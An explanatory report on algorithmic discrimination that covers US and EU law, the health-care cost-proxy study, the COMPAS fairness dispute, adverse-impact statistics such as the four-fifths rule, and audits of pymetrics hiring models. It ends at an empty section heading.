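# Holding institutions to account for algorithmic discrimination

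## What is algorithmic discrimination, and what does accountability for it mean?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system, or a decision based on its output, unjustifiably disadvantages people in a legally protected group. A protected group shares a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The system may be a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past records and uses them to score new people, or fixed rules that someone wrote by hand. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, lenders to score borrowers, and welfare agencies to pick out claimants for fraud checks. The definition also covers cases where the system only produces a score or ranking and a member of staff uses it to make the decision, as often happens.

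A gap between groups is discrimination only if it is unjustified. A lifting test for firefighters will usually pass fewer women than men, but it may be lawful if the job requires the lifting.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

US law offers two ways to prove discrimination at work: disparate treatment, where the employer discriminated intentionally, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule had unequal effects, whatever the employer intended (UNC School of Government, *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration, Part 2*, 2025). The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Under that ruling, a neutral employment practice that falls harder on one race can be unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law*, an America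 First Policy Institute paper that argues for ending the doctrine.

European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of race or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The other EU equality directives define direct discrimination in essentially the same terms, according to O'Cinneide's *Key Concepts in EU Discrimination Legislation*.

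The American and European pairs do not match exactly, because disparate treatment depends on intent and the European definition of direct discrimination does not mention it. A system that marked people down for their ethnicity could therefore discriminate directly under European law even if nobody meant any harm. Xenidis (2025) points out in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* that the label matters in practice because EU law allows only a closed list of exceptions for direct discrimination but an open-ended justification for indirect discrimination.

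Victims of discrimination by automated systems can often show only its effects, because developers commonly leave the protected trait out of the inputs and evidence of intent is hard to find in a model's calculations. These victims may therefore depend on disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent. A 2025 executive order told US federal agencies to play down disparate-impact enforcement. The Education Department now counts a harmful school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also ended its disparate-impact enforcement, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). But an executive order cannot amend statutes or case law, as the law firm Taft stresses in its briefing *Executive Order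 14281*, and people can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal and state law.

### How a system comes to discriminate

Training data are the most familiar source of algorithmic discrimination. If a firm's past hiring decisions favoured men, a model trained on those decisions is likely to favour men in its rankings too. Gaps also cause problems, because a model can learn little about a group that seldom appears in the data.

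Better data would not remove the problem, because developers still have to choose what the model predicts. Databases don't record who is a "good employee" or a "likely offender", so developers use a recorded stand-in, such as supervisors' ratings or police records. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), note that ratings carry the supervisors' biases and that crime records partly reflect which groups the police watch most closely. A model can predict such a stand-in very accurately and reproduce all of its bias.

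Deleting the protected trait from a model's inputs mostly fails to prevent discrimination, because the remaining inputs include proxies, seemingly neutral facts that carry information about the trait. A home address, for instance, can reveal a good deal about ethnic origin. A model may also favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the overall results look equal while individuals face different decision logic because of their group (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*).

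Proxies also make it harder to tell direct from indirect discrimination. Xenidis argues that European judges would probably treat a rule based on residence as indirect discrimination, unless they found residence "inextricably" linked to ethnic origin. The defences available to a company therefore depend on how closely a court thinks the two are correlated.

Raising the threshold, the score needed to pass, can widen the relative gap between two groups' pass rates even if the model and everyone's scores stay the same. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages of 50 and 47, each with a standard deviation of 10. At a threshold of 50, half of the first group and 38% of the second pass, so the second group's pass rate is about three-quarters of the first's. At a threshold of 70, the pass rates are 2.3% and 1.1%, so the second group's is less than half of the first's.

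How staff use the output also matters. One caseworker may treat a fraud score as a reason to look at a file again, while another may treat it as a finding of fraud. Xenidis reports concern that caseworkers in public employment agencies use profiling tools without adequate guidance or training.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows how several of these causes combine. It is also well documented, because the researchers had data that outsiders very rarely get: the system's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health.

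US health systems used the tool to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. The tool calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received the file and considered whether the programme would help. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015.

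Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Around the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function were also worse.

This happened because the tool forecast next year's medical spending, which its maker used as a stand-in for medical need. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs, which at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. All of these patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, to mistrust of the health system, and to the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. A Black patient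 therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to incur the same costs and get the same score.

Let R be the score and Y an outcome. The researchers count the tool as unbiased if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white], meaning that Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome. The equation roughly holds when Y is cost but fails when Y is illness. As long as equally sick Black and white patients generate different costs, a score that predicts cost accurately for both groups must be biased as a prediction of health.

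The study contains two estimates of how much this mattered, and commentators tend to confuse them. The first comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th-percentile line with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows the size of the gap when illness is measured by the number of chronic conditions, and is not the result of a working model.

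The second estimate comes from models that the researchers trained themselves, identical except for the target:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
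| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share but made the model worse at forecasting spending. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, credit a change of target with the whole rise to 46.5%, but retraining achieved less than that. Their description of the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" is still the best short one.

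Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

Legally, this is a case of unequal effects, since race was not an input and nothing in the study suggests intent. Whether a court would find it unlawful would depend on the justification. Predicting cost was reasonable for a programme meant partly to save money, but the same data supported a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that serves the same legitimate aim with a smaller gap between groups.

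### Accountability as a relation

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. Together, they then tested a new target that combined health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. The manufacturer responded well, but it did so voluntarily. The researchers had no power to demand an explanation or impose a penalty if it had ignored them.

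The standard definition of accountability in the strict sense comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he describes a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

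Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something often called accountability. Publishing data is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public beforehand may be valuable, but it is not enough either, because nobody is yet justifying anything they have done. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from a body other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman may expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

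Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI but requires a sanction: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Bovens had avoided the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who often secure redress without any power to punish. Many public bodies that deal with discrimination can investigate and recommend but cannot fine, so Bovens's broader version suits them better, provided that someone can act on what they find. Kun also notes that penalties are a means to a better system. A model cannot owe anyone an explanation, so that obligation has to fall on the people and organisations responsible for it.

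We can therefore test any mechanism by asking who must explain the system's results and to whom, who may judge the explanation, and what can follow if the judgement is bad. The health-care case would do poorly on this test because the explanation was voluntary, the judges were academics, and the only foreseeable consequence was publicity.

### From vendor to affected person

Several parties usually share responsibility for an automated decision. The vendor, which builds or sells the system, chooses the training data and the target. The deployer is the employer, lender, agency or other body that uses the system to decide about people. It typically controls how its staff use the output and often sets the threshold. An auditor may examine the results, a regulator may investigate the vendor or the deployer, and a court may rule on a claim. The affected person suffers the consequences of an error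 and often does not know that a system was used in the decision. In the health-care case, the vendor had chosen cost as the target and the hospital ran the programme that relied on it, so each could have blamed the other.

The main mechanisms strengthen different links in this chain:

- **Bias audits** examine a system's outcomes for differences between groups, usually after someone has built it, and so give a forum something definite to ask about. An audit that takes the target for granted can miss the problem, as Ragnedda and Ruiu warn; one that checked only cost predictions would have passed the health-care tool.
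- **Impact assessments** make an organisation set out a system's likely effects before use, while changing the design or dropping the project is still cheap. They become part of accountability only if someone later holds the organisation to what it wrote.
- **Oversight bodies** can demand information that a private person could not get. They include equality bodies, public institutions that help victims of discrimination, and Xenidis notes that some of these can go to court without an identified victim.
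- **Lawsuits** add a binding judgement and the prospect of compensation, if the claimant can find enough evidence to bring one.
- **Human review** puts a person between the score and the decision, with the power to correct an individual case. The hospital's doctors had that power, and the Black share of enrolled patients ended up within one percentage point of what the scores alone would have given.

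## How is discrimination by an algorithm measured?

Measurement usually starts with two numbers. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome, such as an interview. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose group 1 has n₁ applicants and x₁ of them pass, while group 2, the most selected group, has n₂ applicants and x₂ of them pass. Then:

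- selection rates: s₁ = x₁ / n₁ and s₂ = x₂ / n₂
- impact ratio: r = s₁ / s₂

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against job discrimination. In 2023 it published *Select Issues*, guidance on hiring software, which it later took off its website. In one example from the guidance, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores, and 48 white and 12 Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5.

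### Size and statistical significance

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact and warrants scrutiny. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal agencies.

An impact ratio takes no account of how many people applied, and when few apply, chance alone can produce a low one. The usual check is a pooled two-sample z-test. It assumes that both groups have the same underlying pass rate, q, and estimates it by combining them:

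q = (x₁ + x₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator of the second formula is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance tends to produce when the true rates are equal. So z is the observed gap measured in standard errors. If the true rates are equal, z falls beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in twenty, and analysts call a gap that large statistically significant.

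The table shows both measures for the EEOC's example, a version a quarter of the size, and a very large pool with nearly equal rates.

| Applicants (group 1 and group 2) | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 80 | 30% and 60% | 0.50 | −3.1 |
| 10 and 20 | 30% and 60% | 0.50 | −1.5 |
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 49% and 50% | 0.98 | −4.5 |

A ratio of 0.5 among 30 applicants could easily be due to chance. Among 200,000 applicants, a gap of one percentage point is almost certainly real, but an investigator may think it too small to pursue.

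The Guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold. A ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the group's applicants atypical. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may also consider results over a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.

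People combine the two checks differently. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) told investigators that the ratio alone was normally enough, except where an employer made large numbers of selections. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the absolute value of z is at least 1.96.

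### Why the four-fifths rule is not the legal test

In their 1979 answers, the agencies said that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition" but was meant to keep their attention on serious gaps. Computer scientists later turned it into a formula and called it "disparate impact", the name of the legal theory. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how the formula then spread into popular fairness software. It argues that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to significance tests. In 2023, the EEOC similarly warned that it might not accept a passing ratio as proof that a procedure was lawful.

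The ratio is relevant only to the first step of a disparate-impact case, where the claimant shows that a particular practice causes a gap. The employer can then argue that the practice is a business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

Even the first step requires choices that the formula doesn't specify. To test whether a fire service serving Brooklyn hires too few women, for example, an analyst could compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Watkins and colleagues point out that some claims have failed because the claimants chose too broad a comparison.

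The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Suppose 98% of men and 90% of women pass an automated identity check. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold, yet women fail five times as often as men. Some software also wrongly divides by the majority group's rate, whereas the Guidelines divide by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate, which may be a minority.

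In a 2026 legal opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel calls the Guidelines unconstitutional. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Most of the Office's detailed objections concern the studies that employers must produce to justify a test, but one concerns measurement. The Office argues that almost every hiring practice has some adverse effect on some group, and that an employer often cannot know which group until it does the calculations. It argues that the Guidelines therefore bring race into nearly every hiring decision.

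The same opinion accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, so selection rates would remain useful in court even if its reasoning prevailed. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) stresses. The EEOC nevertheless plans to rescind its interpretation of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and leave other agencies' interpretations unchanged, according to the National Law Review.

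### Which applicants belong in one comparison

A system can look fair across all its users and still produce a large gap in one job. In this invented example, the same system screens applicants for warehouse and finance jobs:

| Jobs | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio of the less selected group | z (Black minus white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 560 of 800 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.86 (white) | 2.7 |
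| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.50 (Black) | −7.6 |
| Both together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.97 (white) | 0.9 |

Black applicants for finance jobs pass at half the rate of white applicants, and a z-score of −7.6 makes chance a very unlikely explanation. The system recommended 60 of them, but would have recommended 120 at the white rate. The pooled figures make the system appear to treat the two groups alike because most Black applicants sought warehouse jobs, where they did well.

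The finding therefore depends on the unit of analysis. There is good reason to analyze each job separately, since a Black applicant rejected for a finance post gains nothing when another Black applicant is selected for a warehouse job. The EEOC's 1979 answers also direct employers to assess each job's selection process. Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should do the same when a vendor serves many employers. For the vendor pymetrics, they found adverse impact in individual positions that its pooled figures had concealed. They also note that New York City's guidance on mandatory audits does not address the distinction between pooled and position-level results.

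An analyst can compare applicants within each job and still calculate one overall result. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares the number of Black applicants who passed with the number expected if both groups had been recommended at the same rate within each job. In the example, the expected number is 544 in the warehouse and 108 in finance, or 652 in total, but only 620 passed. The shortfall of 32 gives a z of about −3.7, whereas the pooled z was 0.9. The test can't replace the separate figures for each job, because it subtracts the 16 extra warehouse recommendations from the 48 missing finance ones.

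Measured discrimination can also depend on which stage of hiring is examined. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" policy, federal agencies usually take no action over the separate components of a selection process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. The final figures could look balanced because an employer's interviewers favoured a group that its screening algorithm had rejected too often, even though the rejected applicants never reached an interview. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), however, the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not defeat a claim about a discriminatory component.

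Selection rates also leave out anyone who never became an applicant. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited five years of records from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which uses a vendor's platform to search for candidates. The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. A selection rate can't be calculated for a group with no candidates, so the group's absence shows up only in a comparison with the outside population.

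### Errors, predictions and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates do not show whether a system's predictions were right. Other measures compare the predictions with what later happened. In 2016, two of these measures led to opposite conclusions about COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that gave US courts an estimate of how likely a defendant was to commit another crime.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported the results in *Machine Bias* (2016). ProPublica's data give these figures, which count a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending:

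| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not charged again, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those charged again, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share charged again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the tool's errors. Among people who were not charged again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. This comparison reflects a standard called error-rate balance, or equalized odds, under which a tool should make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups.

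Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the people who received one in one group and 59% in the other were charged again. This standard is called equal predictive value. Researchers found bias in the health-care algorithm using a related test, which checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill.

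Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why the two standards conflict, using an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a tool that flags likely reoffenders:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
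- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

The identity follows from counting. Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since these are 60% of everyone it flags, it also flags 200 people who do not reoffend. The group has 500 non-reoffenders, so the false-positive rate is 0.40.

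In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.3, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them. For 60% of its flags to be correct, as in the first group, it must also flag 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders, a false-positive rate of about 0.17. The tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, yet a non-reoffender in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged.

When base rates differ, a tool that wrongly flags anyone cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups unless it catches no reoffenders at all. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). More data will not remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect.

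The result does not justify any particular gap in false-positive rates, because a more accurate tool can shrink the gap. With a positive predictive value of 0.9 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, the same base rates give false-positive rates of 0.10 and about 0.04.

The mathematics also does not determine which measure should give way. If a legislature required the false-positive rate in the first group to fall from 0.40 to 0.17 while the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool would miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs detaining people who would not have reoffended against the crimes of people whom the court releases.

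A legislature could instead let the PPV differ between groups. In practice this often means setting different thresholds, so that two people with the same score are treated differently because of their race. That raises the problem of disparate treatment. Alternatively, the legislature could change what happens to people with high scores. A false positive does far less harm if it leads to a reminder to attend court than if it leads to jail.

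The base rate itself may be biased, because ProPublica's data recorded new charges, which share the policing bias of other crime records.

Equal selection rates can also conflict with accuracy. A predictor that made no mistakes would clear 50% of the first group and 70% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. Hiring audits still rely mainly on selection rates because an employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so it cannot count its false negatives.

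### Small groups, combined traits and many tests

Splitting results by job and by group leaves fewer people in each comparison. If 18 people pass in one group of 30 and 12 pass in another, the impact ratio is 0.67, but the difference is not statistically significant (z is about 1.5). It becomes significant only at 19 against 11. An audit of groups this small will miss much real discrimination, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the system is fair.

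The official remedies for small groups are crude. The 1979 answers call for impact calculations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force, the applicants or the employer's workforce, depending on the decision. Bommasani and colleagues leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. Ferrara proposes a method that adapts to group size. It uses a conventional significance test for large groups. For small groups, it uses Bayesian inference, which estimates how probable different gaps are. It also identifies the smallest gap that could be detected in a group of that size, so an auditor can tell whether a test found no gap or included too few people to know.

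Combinations of traits make the problem worse. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the system passes 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women. Men and women pass at the same rate, 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. Yet the impact ratio for Black women, compared with white women, is 0.67, and the gap is statistically significant.

The 1979 answers did not require comparing such subgroups, on the reasoning that a procedure fair to each race and each sex was unlikely to harm a group defined by both, but the example shows that it can. By 2023 the EEOC was treating adverse impact on a combined group, such as Asian women, as a potential violation in its own right.

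The Barcelona audit found no statistically significant difference between men and women overall, but an impact ratio of 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, which Galdón-Clavell treats with caution because it rests on only 285 records. Many subgroups that combine characteristics will be smaller than that. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so 1,000 applicants would average 25 per subgroup.

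Testing many jobs or subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 jobs in which the true rates are equal, about five will show a significant gap by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the jobs flagged. It uses each job's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and flags the jobs up to that rank.

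Suppose an auditor tests ten jobs. Five have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the other five have p-values above 0.05. Without the correction, the auditor would flag the first five jobs. With it, the limits for those five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the auditor flags only the first three, whose p-values are within their limits.

At pymetrics, the correction reduced the share of positions found to have adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figure for their main results but suggest that the uncorrected one may matter just as much for enforcement, since an agency can investigate individual employers. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary inquiry, while discrimination that the agency misses may continue for years.

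### Measuring without data on race, sex or disability

All these calculations require knowing which group each person belongs to. Many deployers don't have this information, and sometimes the law restricts its collection. US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race when people apply for most kinds of credit, but they require many mortgage lenders to collect this information.

By contrast, the Guidelines direct US employers to keep records showing the impact of their selection procedures by sex and by race or ethnic group. If an employer has not kept these records and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact. But the Guidelines do not cover age or disability discrimination. Disability is also hard to capture in a single rate, because a timed video game may exclude an applicant with a hand tremor but cause a deaf applicant no trouble.

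In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end a separate federal source of data, the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workers. The commission has now voted 2–1 to do so, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The EEOC had used such data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not supply selection rates, but they could help investigators decide where to look. Some employers may still have to collect the information under state laws or the Guidelines, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

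**Self-report** is the most direct way to get the missing data, but many people are never asked or do not answer. Only 40.2% of applicants in the pymetrics data had reported their race, partly because each employer decided whether the vendor could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result, because some affected applicants go uncounted and some positions have too few answers to test. In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked gender and 14.5% lacked country of origin. Missing answers can also distort the rates if people who decline to answer fare differently from those who reply.

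**Inference** uses names and addresses to estimate race. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood of living there gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, has used this method of estimating race from surname and area to examine lenders.

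Such estimates can be useful for large groups, but their errors tend to make real gaps look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 48% for Black applicants and 64% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If one in five people in each estimated group belongs to the other, the measured rates become 51.2% and 60.8%. The ratio rises to 0.84, and the system appears to pass.

That calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. If the method mistakes well-off Black borrowers in mostly white areas for white borrowers, it may exaggerate the gap in loan approvals instead. Names and addresses also reveal almost nothing about disability.

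In the EU, the main obstacle to measuring discrimination is data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health, which covers much information about disability. Sex and age are not included, so a European employer can usually check its results for women or older applicants more easily than for ethnic minorities or disabled people.

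The EU AI Act of 2024 created an exception that let vendors of high-risk systems (those in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring) process special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The vendor had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It also had to restrict access to the data, document why it needed them, and delete them once it had corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period.

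In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to extend this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk list, and to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The amendments agreed in 2026 kept "strictly necessary". The permission removes one legal barrier but does not oblige applicants to reveal their ethnicity or health. The original conditions also barred other parties from accessing the data, which could make it difficult for a vendor to share the data with an outside auditor.

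## What do records from systems in real use show?

A vendor's own records are the most direct evidence of how its system treats people, but outside researchers rarely see them. Two studies from 2026 are exceptions, one using data from the hiring vendor pymetrics and the other using data from Barcelona's public employment agency. In both, the pooled figures look close to equal, but marked gaps appear when the researchers divide them by job, salary or type of contract.

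### How pymetrics turned games into recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion. The average position drew 2,404 applications, far more than its hiring managers could read.

pymetrics judged applicants by how they played 12 or 16 short online games, not by their résumés. In one game, players pop balloons, which is meant to reveal their appetite for risk. Others are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning ability. The models used only this gameplay and had no access to names, race or sex.

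*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics built a model for each client's role. First, 50 to 100 of the client's best current employees in the role played the games. pymetrics then drew a comparison group from its database of past players. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of examples, learned which patterns of play set the employees apart. The model therefore predicted how closely an applicant resembled the firm's current high performers, as a stand-in for how well the applicant would do the job.

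Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate group of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each protected group. It released the model only if every impact ratio was at least 0.8. If no model passed, pymetrics worked with the client to revise the choice of employees or abandoned the attempt.

Each deployed model gave applicants a score between 0 and 1, and those who scored above 0.5 were marked "recommend". On average across positions, 58.2% of applicants received that mark. Employers made the final decision, but Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because employers with so many applicants were very unlikely to consider those people further.

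### Adverse impact, position by position

The pooled selection rates differ by less than six percentage points. For Black applicants, the pooled impact ratio is 52.5% divided by 58.3%, or 0.90, and no group falls below 0.8. The position-level results look very different:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact, before correction | Positions with adverse impact, after correction |
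|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The percentages of positions are based only on those with enough data, out of 1,746 in total. For Black applicants, the researchers found adverse impact in 82 of 772 positions after correcting for multiple tests. The other 974 positions had too little information about race to show whether there was adverse impact.

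The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from people who identified as Black, or 25.87% of the roughly 154,600 applications that this group submitted. Of about 120,000 Black applicants, 36,921, or 30.70%, applied to at least one of these positions. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary from the university's AI institute, reports the first as a share of applicants.

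Both percentages measure exposure, since they include Black applicants whom the models recommended. To estimate the harm, the researchers calculated how many more applications would have succeeded if the models had recommended Black applicants for each of the 82 positions at the rate of that position's most selected racial group. They found 11,513, or about 29 for every 100 applications that Black applicants sent to those positions. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the most selected group in a position may owe part of its lead to chance.

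Adverse impact was more common in some occupations than in others. It affected Black applicants in 8 of the 48 computing and mathematical positions with enough data, but in only 2 of 64 sales positions. Averaging the ratios by occupation hid adverse impact almost as much as pooling all the positions did. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which any race's average ratio fell below 0.8. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions (1.75% of those tested) and men in one.

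These results need not contradict the 2021 audit, in which Wilson and colleagues confirmed that pymetrics carried out its fairness test as described. The audit, which pymetrics funded and some of its employees co-wrote, covered only the testing before release. pymetrics said it also monitored results from real applicants, which the auditors did not examine. A model can pass the test and still produce adverse impact if the people who apply for a particular job play differently from the reference group, though nobody has established that this happened.

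The records do not show why the models favoured some groups. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, offers two guesses in Smith's *Q&A* (2026). Gameplay may act as a proxy for race, because someone who has lived in poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The employees whose play trained the models may also have come from workforces with little diversity.

### Rejection by every employer

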